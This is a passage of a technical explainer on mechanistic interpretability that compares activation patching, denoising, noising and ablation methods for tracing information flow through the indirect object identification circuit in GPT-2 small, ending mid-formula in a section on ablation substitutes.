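# Measuring information flow in a transformer by intervention, with the methods compared on GPT-2 small

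## GPT-2 small, the indirect object task and the known circuit

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs, step by step. Most of this research is on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each word or word fragment in its input, and it has to combine information from different positions in the text to continue a sentence sensibly. Researchers therefore often ask which positions pass information to which others, and through which parts of the network.

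Researchers usually trace information flow in a transformer by intervention, which means changing one internal quantity while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. Different ways of making this change often give different results, so it is useful to have a case where somebody has already worked out the mechanism by hand. The standard case is indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence-completion task, in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

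### How a transformer moves information

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every component then takes the current vector as its input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector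 by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so 144 heads, and 124 million parameters in all, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives the figures. The heads in a layer run side by side. Take one head, working at position $i$. It multiplies the vector at $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. For position $i$ and every earlier position $j$ it computes a key, with a matrix $W_K$, and a value, with a matrix $W_V$. The match between the query and each key fixes how much weight each position gets:

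$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

Here 64 is the length of the query and key vectors (768 divided among 12 heads), and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. When a head puts much of its weight on a position, people say that it "attends to" that position. The head then sums the values with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$:

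$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that the two halves of this computation can be analyzed separately. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

After the attention heads of each layer comes an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), a small network with one nonlinear step in the middle, which GPT-2 applies to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. That gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the components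 have added, each logit is a sum too, with one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out. (A normalisation step that rescales the vector makes this slightly less tidy in practice.)

Only the attention formula involves a second position, $j$. The MLP layers, the normalisation and the unembedding each take the vector at one position and return something for that same position. Without the attention heads, replacing "Mary" with "Sarah" in the prompt would not change the vector at the final "to", and the model could predict the next word only from "to" itself. Attention heads must therefore carry any information about the earlier names to the end of the sentence.

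Attention heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones, sometimes in several steps. Once a head has written something about "John" into the vector at the next word, "went", a head in a later layer can copy it from "went" to a later position. By the middle layers, the vector at a position may hold a lot of information unrelated to the word there.

### Flow and attention weight

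In this line of work, information flow means the causal effect on a chosen output of what one position or component passes to another. It is not measured in bits. If an experimenter stops the final "to" from receiving anything from "Mary" and the model's preference for "Mary" collapses, then information flowed from "Mary" to "to". If the preference doesn't change, either nothing relevant flowed between them or something else compensated for the loss.

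Measuring information flow requires an experiment because the attention pattern alone doesn't show it. In the formula for $h_i$, position $i$ receives from position $j$ the weight $A_{ij}$ times the vector $W_O W_V x_j$, which can be nearly zero even when the weight is large. Ferrando and colleagues make this objection to methods that rely on the weights alone. The weights must also add up to one, so a head puts its weight somewhere even when no position has useful information. A large vector still has no effect on which name the model predicts if no later component uses it, if another head cancels it, or if it is the same for every prompt. A head can also attend strongly to the correct name and lower its score, as two heads in GPT-2 small do.

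### The task and its measure

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced IOI as a task for this kind of study. An IOI sentence names two people and then names one of them again as the giver of something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in both orders, using first names, places and objects that are each a single token.

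Five positions have standard labels. IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 is the first mention of the subject, "John", and S1+1 is the token after it, here "went". S2 is the second "John". END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other.

To score the model, Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject's name. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so the logit difference fixes the odds between the two names:

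$$\frac{p(\text{IO})}{p(\text{S})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})}$$

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library that many people use for such experiments, includes a prompt of this type on which "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" one of 15.35. The difference of 2.74 corresponds to odds of $e^{2.74}$, or about 15 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

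The mean probability of the right name was only 49%. Much of the rest can go to continuations such as "the" or "them", which the logit difference is designed to exclude. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that the parts of the model that recognise that a name is due should raise both names about equally, so their effects cancel and leave the choice between the two. On a single prompt, the difference still includes a fixed bias in the model, which favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence, nearly a third of the usual effect. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this bias.

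Measured accuracy on the task depends on what counts as correct. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares only the two names and reports 884 errors in 100,000 prompts (99.1% accuracy), close to the original figure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, presumably because it also counts a prompt as a failure when a token other than the two names ranks highest.

### The circuit

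A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is thought to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit for IOI of 26 heads in seven classes. They found it by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another, but the circuit is easier to follow in the order the model computes it. Heads are labelled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

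The circuit first detects, at S2, that "John" has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0, do this directly by attending from S2 to S1, the earlier copy of the same token, and writing a signal at S2. A second route has two steps. At S1+1, previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to S1 and write that the preceding token was "John". Induction heads, such as 5.5 and 6.9, then attend from S2 to S1+1, because their query at S2 matches the key at S1+1, which now contains "John".

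Earlier work found that in a text of the form A B … A, induction heads attend to B and raise the probability that B comes next. That would be useless in an IOI sentence, where "went" is not the right word after the second "John". Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuit instead uses the output of these heads as a sign that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to the position of the first "John", though they did not work out how the pointer arises.

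The signal from S1 to S2 mostly carries information about position, not the name "John". When the experimenters replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences in which the position information was different, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, the next class in the chain. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. If an experiment's altered prompt replaces "John" with another name in both places, the signal therefore hardly changes, and an important connection appears unused.

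The four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, carry the result to END. From there they put on average 0.51 of their attention on S2, and their output changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to S1. Wang and colleagues separated two parts of this output, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, by substituting S-inhibition output from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the name information was random and to −0.99 when the position information pointed to the wrong name. With both reversed it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as firmly as it had preferred "Mary". Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name. The position information seems to be relative to S2, because lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference. Nanda finds the same transfer with a coarser method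 that copies the whole residual stream at one position from one run to another. The information about who the second subject is stays at S2 until layers 7 and 8, then appears at the last token.

The name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are the last step of the circuit. They work at END, attend to IO, and add a vector that raises the logit of whatever name they attend to. Their average attention to IO was 0.59. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured 0.58 on their own 500 sentences. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the attention moved to the other name, as expected if information from S2 controls where these heads attend. To check that the heads copy names in general, the original team multiplied the vectors at name positions by each head's value and output matrices and looked at which tokens came out.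 The name at that position was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two more classes of head work at END. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, read the same position as the name movers but write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against high-loss mistakes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls 10.7 a copy-suppression head, a term from later work by McDougall and colleagues. The eight backup name movers (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) matter little in a normal run but partly replace the regular name movers when an experimenter disables them. Of these, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1, 11.2 prefers S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively.

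The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, although the model needs them. Disabling the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference, and disabling all the others brings it to −1.1. The omission matters less for tracing which tokens pass information to which, because an MLP layer can transform the information at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

### Five connections to look for

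If a class of heads works at position $i$ and reads from position $j$, then blocking information from $j$ to $i$ should change the logit difference. By this reasoning, the circuit has five connections between tokens that a good method should find.

| Connection | In the example | Heads | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S1+1 | first "John" to "went" | previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | that the preceding token was "John" |
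| S1 to S2 | first "John" to second "John" | duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | that "John" is a repeat, and where the first one stands |
| S1+1 to S2 | "went" to second "John" | induction: 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | the same, by the second route |
| S2 to END | second "John" to "to" | S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | which position and which name to avoid |
| IO to END | "Mary" to "to" | name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | the name itself |

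A head can only use what earlier layers have written, so the previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 come before the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, followed by the S-inhibition heads and then the name movers. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are weaker members of their classes, with less focused attention patterns. Head 5.8 gives S1+1 less than a tenth of its attention but still has a measurable effect on the answer, so discarding small attention weights can miss real effects.

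The five connections are a small fraction of the 91 pairs of an earlier and a later position that fourteen tokens make. They may not be equally easy to detect. Information about "John" reaches S2 by two routes, and blocking one leaves the other open, so S1 to S2 and S1+1 to S2 could each look less important than the information they both carry. S2 to END has no parallel route in the circuit. From IO to END, some heads help and others hurt, and any token-level measurement gives only their net effect. A sixth connection would not necessarily be a false positive, because some of the backup heads, for example, read S1 from END.

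### A yardstick made by intervention

The task is popular largely because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* lists among its advantages single-token answers that are easy to score, templates that vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings to compare with. The other name in the prompt also provides a natural wrong answer, and the model is small enough to test every head in turn. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and tests six search algorithms on it. *IBCircuit* (2026) follows Conmy and colleagues in treating the search for a circuit as a classification problem, with the published components as the correct positives. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the published circuit the "ground truth".

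The known circuit is an imperfect standard for judging other methods. Wang and colleagues identified its heads by intervening, mostly by replacing activations with ones from sentences that contain three unrelated names. Testing for agreement with their list therefore favours methods that resemble theirs. The list also depends partly on cut-offs. They included the eight backup heads because each had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class, a choice they call arbitrary. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR website still counts 28 heads, rather than 26. The 26 heads on their own retain 87% of the logit difference, so there may be other parts that nobody has listed.

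Other procedures find different sets of heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time, every head they detected belonged to the circuit, but they missed most of the name movers. They took this as a sign that path patching and extensive manual inspection are both necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no single combination of method and metric recovers the full circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* swaps head outputs at the last position between prompts, looks for the smallest set that suffices, and finds three of the four S-inhibition heads. A low recovery score alone doesn't show whether a method misses something or whether some heads count as part of the circuit only under the procedure that first found them.

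Some evidence for the known circuit does not depend on intervening in a running model. The copying test on the name movers uses their weight matrices, and the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads show the expected attention patterns on random strings of tokens. A third test looks at the model's behaviour. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With "John" in the inserted sentence instead, the figure was 0.4%.

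## Patching one component: the prompt pair, the direction and the output measure

Activation patching is the simplest of the interventions used to find circuits like the one for IOI. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis, though these names don't always refer to the same variant. The result depends on how the two prompts differ, which run supplies the activation, and how the experimenter measures the output. On GPT-2 small, changing any of these can change which heads look important.

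### The procedure

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" as the clean prompt, with the answer "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the result is a corrupted prompt with the answer "John". Both prompts have fourteen tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. To test head 9.9, an experimenter goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save ("cache") the output of every head.
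2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still as "Mary" minus "John". It should now be negative.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches head 9.9, replace that head's output with the one from step 1. Let the model finish as usual.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2, then repeat step 3 for the next head.

Components before head 9.9 and the other heads in layer 9 keep their corrupted values, while later components compute from the altered residual stream. The measured effect therefore includes both 9.9's direct contribution to the logits and its indirect effect through later heads and MLP layers. Separating the two requires path patching.

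The same steps work for larger and smaller pieces of the model. Exchanging the whole residual stream at each position in each layer, one at a time, takes 12 × 14 = 168 patched runs per prompt pair. Exchanging each head's output at all positions at once takes 144, and exchanging each head at each position separately takes 2,016. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream and using the results to choose which smaller pieces to test.

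Patching a head's output shows where information arrives, but not where it came from. If restoring head 9.9's output at END raises the score for "Mary", then relevant information reached END through that head. But the saved output is a weighted sum over every position the head attended to, so showing that the information came from IO also requires the head's attention pattern or an intervention on the attention itself.

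Patching also detects only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. The parts of GPT-2 small that identify the text as English, or predict that a name will follow "gave a book to", produce nearly the same outputs in both runs, so exchanging those outputs changes almost nothing. This usefully isolates the choice between the two names from the rest of the computation, but a head with no measured effect may still be essential for processing the sentence.

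### Denoising and noising

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, as in the steps above, is called denoising. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. Researchers use denoising to find which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, and noising to find which ones the model needs to keep it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring the importance of components in transformers.

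Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising are not symmetric. In the IOI circuit, for example, the clean output of S-inhibition head 8.6 already reflects what the duplicate-token and induction heads did in the clean run, so restoring it can repair part of the answer while those earlier heads stay corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that 8.6 carries useful information at that point, but not how the information got there. Heads that depend on one another or back one another up also rank differently in the two directions.

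Raw changes in logit difference are hard to compare between prompts, so experimenters usually divide by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run. For denoising, the normalised effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch. The effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the gap. For noising, the numerator becomes clean minus patched. If a corrupted activation lowers the clean run from 3 to 1.5, the effect is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

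An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the output measure, and an effect of 1 means full restoration (or, for noising, full loss). Restoring a head that works against the right answer gives a negative effect, and restoring a helpful head without the heads that normally oppose it can push the effect above 1. The effects of separate heads need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

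When the corrupted prompt reverses the answer, a patch can raise the score just by damaging the model. If the damage left "Mary" and "John" with equal logits, the logit difference would go from −3 to 0 and the patch would score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted model puts a high probability on the wrong name, so any indiscriminate damage lowers that probability and looks like progress. They recommend checking the two names separately. If the corrupted prompt contains neither name, the corrupted logit difference is already near zero, so the same damage scores close to zero.

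Small gaps between the clean and corrupted logit differences cause a different problem, because dividing by a small gap inflates the effect. If a prompt pair has a clean logit difference of 3 and a corrupted one of 2.9, a shift of 0.2 becomes an effect of 2. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which narrows the set of prompts that the average describes. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this left 229 of 256 pairs. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) keeps all its conditions but alters some of the values, capping the extremes at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Neither method matters much for IOI when the corruption swaps the answer, because the average logit difference on ordinary prompts is 3.56, which makes the gap between clean and corrupted about 7.

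### One head at a time on 500 prompts

Before 2023, most papers on patching used their own corruption method and output measure. Zhang and Nanda made what they believe was the first systematic comparison. For IOI they took 500 prompts, corrupted only the S2 token, and denoised one attention head at a time, patching its output at all positions. They counted a head as "detected" if its effect was at least two standard deviations away from the mean effect over all heads. This rule replaces judgement by eye, but the threshold depends on the other heads' effects. A few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation, which can leave heads with moderate effects undetected.

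They corrupted S2 in two ways. In symmetric token replacement, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", as in the example above, which gives an ordinary IOI sentence with the other answer. With Gaussian noise, they kept the token but added random numbers to its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to locate factual recall in a model. It is practical because it needs no second prompt.

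Each corruption was tested with three output measures: the probability of the right name, the logit difference, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one. The table gives the number of heads detected in each class, counting only the stronger heads in the duplicate-token and induction classes.

| Corruption of S2 | Measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
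|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Name swap | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Patching with a name swap and the logit difference detects seven heads, of which 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 help and 10.7 and 11.10 hurt. Using noise instead adds only duplicate-token head 3.0, so the two corruptions nearly agree on this measure. They differ more under probability and KL divergence, and with both of those measures noise misses S-inhibition head 8.10 and name mover 9.9. None of the six combinations of corruption and measure detects name movers 9.6 and 10.0, S-inhibition head 7.3, induction head 6.9 or duplicate-token head 0.1.

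All the detected heads belong to the published circuit, but at most eight of the circuit's 26 heads exceed the threshold with an effect in the right direction. Patching only one head at a time would give a plausible chain from head 5.5 through the S-inhibition heads to head 9.9, but it would not reveal that two other name movers do the same job as 9.9.

### Why noise and name swaps differ

Noise makes one helpful head, 0.10, appear harmful when the output measure is probability or KL divergence. On clean prompts, this weaker duplicate-token head helps by attending from S2 to S1, but Zhang and Nanda found that this behaviour largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noised embedding almost directly. The name swap did not make the head appear harmful.

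The name swap only redirects the name movers' attention to the other name, but noise splits it between the two, with 0.26 on IO (down from 0.58) and 0.21 on S1. This roughly even split may not mean that noise broke the mechanism. With S2 unreadable, nothing marks either name as the repeated one, so an intact mechanism might divide its attention in the same way.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives a better test, because their output largely determines which name the name movers attend to. After a name swap, restoring their clean output gave a normalised effect of 1.04, which is full recovery, and the name movers' attention nearly returned to normal. Under noise, the same patch gave only 0.49 and the attention did not recover. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, so that a clean signal from the S-inhibition heads is no longer enough, but they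 call the evidence tentative. The result does show that under noise a patch can fail even when it restores the right heads.

On other tasks, noise and replacement differ more, and either can give the larger effect, so no fixed correction converts one kind of result into the other. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Replacing "45" with "01" identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4 as helpful when scored by logit difference, and earlier studies with more elaborate methods had found the first four. Adding noise to the same token identified 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1 and 10.4 as helpful and three more heads as harmful. On factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as replacement did. On addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter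 GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four.

The experimenter also chooses how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right completion. *Trust, but Don't Verify* still uses this method, which Heimersheim and Nanda described in 2024 as having fallen out of use. It adds noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and averages over ten random draws.

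*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses noise as its default corruption. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of coherent English. To check whether the noise affected its conclusions, the paper repeats the main measurements with neutral words instead, and every structural claim held. The paper predicts that a degenerate baseline will inflate recovery percentages by widening the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but a wider gap alone would lower them, because it makes the denominator larger. The net distortion depends on how much of the general damage a patch also repairs, so the percentages are less trustworthy than the locations found by patching.

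Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and using noise only when no suitable token of the same length exists. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) follows this advice in a transformer that writes mathematical formulas. It replaces an operator such as "sin" with a closely related one, citing the risk of pushing the model outside its normal range.

### Which tokens to change

An experimenter who replaces names in an IOI prompt still has to choose which ones to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different replacements can trace. The table applies their scheme to a clean prompt of the form "Mary and John … John" and adds a row for a corruption that Zhang and Nanda tested.

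| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name comes twice | the name and the position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | the names trade places throughout | the name, with its position fixed |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | both names, in the same pattern | where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name comes twice | the detection of a repeated name |
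| Alice and Bob … John | S1 and IO | where the model handles the values of these names |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all three names | all of the above together |

Zhang and Nanda ran the patching experiment again on 500 prompts, replacing S1 and IO with unrelated names and leaving S2 unchanged. Using logit difference as the measure, they detected only the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and both negative name movers. They no longer detected the S-inhibition heads, which had dominated the results when S2 was corrupted. Adding noise to S1 and IO gave the same five heads.

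The circuit's structure may explain this. When only S2 changes, both names are still in the prompt, and the name movers in the corrupted run attend to the wrong one. Restoring an S-inhibition head redirects several name movers at once, whereas restoring a single name mover corrects only that head and leaves the others writing "John". When the corrupted prompt begins with "Alice and Bob", it doesn't contain "Mary", so redirecting attention can't recover the name, but the saved output of a name mover already contains it.

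Corrupting S2 mainly reveals what passes from S2 to END, and corrupting S1 and IO mainly reveals what passes from IO to END. Either experiment alone would give a misleading account of which connection matters. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens whenever the task allows it.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small, specific changes to the prompt while exploring, because these narrow down what a component tracks. A narrow set of prompts also makes denoising more sensitive, which it usually needs, and noising less sensitive. To confirm a finished account of a mechanism, they recommend varying everything the account includes. For IOI, this can be done with corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names, a distribution Wang and colleagues call pABC.

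### Scoring the output

Probability is the most intuitive measure, and it can miss heads that hurt the right answer. The effect of a denoising patch on the probability of the indirect object is

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{patched}}(\text{IO}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{IO}) \ge -P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{IO})$$

because a probability cannot fall below zero. After the S2 swap, the probability of the original name averages only 0.03, so no head can score lower than −0.03. Over all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the cut for harmful heads at −0.027. To pass it, a restored head would have to push the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to below 0.003.

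Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and missed the threshold. That score corresponds to losing about three quarters of the remaining probability, a large relative change but a small absolute one. Under Gaussian noise the corrupted probability is 0.13, so it has more room to fall, and both negative name movers pass the threshold. Under pABC the probability of the original name is 0.0005, so probability detects neither negative head, while the logit difference still can.

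The same compression affects helpful heads. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. A head that always makes the same contribution to the logits can therefore have a large measured effect on one prompt and almost none on another. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. It is nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so a head's contribution to it stays roughly the same size regardless of what other heads add.

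The KL divergence compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the clean one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The effect of a patch is how much it reduces this distance. Any departure from the clean output counts, including one that makes the right answer too likely. A drawback is that the measure also picks up changes in continuations such as "the" or "them". In the S2 experiments, it detected both negative name movers. With S1 and IO corrupted, it detected all three name movers but neither of the negative ones. Of the three measures, only the logit difference detected both negative name movers in all four combinations of corruption method and corrupted tokens.

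Other measures have narrower uses. The logarithm of the right name's probability avoids some of the compression at the low end, but it stops rising once the model clearly favours that name, and it doesn't distinguish a head that raises "Mary" from one that raises both names. Accuracy changes only when a patch moves one answer past another, so a head that contributes steadily may seem irrelevant, while one that happens to change the order seems responsible for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy suitable for checking a finished circuit but poor for finding one. They recommend computing several measures, since running the model takes most of the compute, and trusting the logit difference most where the measures disagree.

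The choice of measure can also change which token position looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in its middle. When they replaced the subject, the summed effects at the last token were 4.33 times those at the middle tokens by probability, but 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. The middle tokens therefore had the larger effect in the last case, which reverses the usual account of where the model retrieves the fact.

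In those experiments the authors patched five neighbouring MLP layers at once, which is called sliding window patching. They compared this with patching each layer singly and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the output measure, the highest effect in the middle layers was 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10. Patched layers can work together or shield one another from corrupted information, so a peak should be attributed to the whole window. The authors advise patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

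Later papers use different measures. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses denoising on 160 prompt pairs in Qwen3-4B. It reports the logit difference together with the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers, which show whether a patch raises one or lowers the other. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compares the logit of the clean answer, the logit of the corrupted answer and the difference between them, and finds no significant difference in the flow of information. This supports using any of the three logit measures, but the comparison did not test probability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still scores attention heads by the probability of the expected token. The floor at zero does less harm there than in a search for the whole circuit, because the paper looks for heads that push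 the model towards the right answer.

### Repeating the experiments in 2026

Two recent studies that use patching on IOI in GPT-2 small bear on these recommendations. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) changed the pair of names but kept their order, as in "Alice and Bob … Bob", then restored each head's output at END. The normalised effects on logit difference were 1.02 for head 9.9, 0.32 for 9.6, 0.11 for 10.0 and −0.54 for 10.7. The three heads with the largest positive effects are the three name movers. (Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover.) The S-inhibition heads also act at END, but none is among the top three, which is consistent with a corruption that changes the names but not the position of the repeated one.

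The effects changed little with the wording. With new places and objects, head 9.9 restored 1.07 times the gap. With a different sentence frame ("After … arrived at …, it was … who handed …"), it restored 0.96 times the gap, and head 10.7 stayed at −0.54. The study is small, with 16 names and at least part of the patching on only 30 prompt pairs, but it supports using the logit difference and restoring activations from a matched prompt. It also shows that the effects can't be read as shares of the gap, since head 9.9 alone accounts for slightly more than the whole gap while two other heads still make positive contributions.

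Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and listed the reverse as future work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran both directions on 1,000 prompt pairs, ranked all heads by each method, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.919 with swapped names but only 0.509 with pABC prompts, which use three unrelated names. The choice of direction therefore changes the ranking little when names are swapped, but much more when they are unrelated.

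Whether the induction heads appear also depends on the corruption. With pABC prompts, head 5.5 ranks second of all 144 heads under noising. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which changing S2 to "Mary" made 5.5 detectable, but the two corruptions probably differ. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe swapping the name tokens. If they swap them throughout the sentence, the repeated name stays in the same positions. The induction heads mostly pass on information about position, so their output would hardly change. Replacing S2 alone moves the first mention of the repeated name from the fourth token to the second, which changes their output.

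The advice to use matched prompts and the logit difference has held up well on this task. Name swaps, though generally preferred, don't suit every test, because a swap can keep the model's inputs natural and still leave unchanged the information that a connection carries. Testing the route from S1 through S1+1 to S2, for example, requires a corruption that changes the position of the repeated name or removes the repetition.

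## Ablation with zeros, means and other substitutes

Patching needs a second prompt that matches the first. Changing the names in an IOI sentence produces one, but many texts, such as newspaper paragraphs, have no obvious match. Even on IOI, an experimenter may want to measure a head's total contribution, not only its response to a change of name. In these cases researchers use ablation. They run the model on one prompt and overwrite a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about that prompt. Later layers still compute with whatever vector they receive, so no substitute is equivalent to inserting nothing, and the choice of substitute can greatly change a head's measured effect.

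### Four substitutes

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the existing options and add one of their own. Write $a(x)$ for a component's output on prompt $x$ and $\tilde a$ for the value that replaces it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & \tilde a = 0 \\
\text{mean:}\quad & \tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R}\,[a(x')] \\
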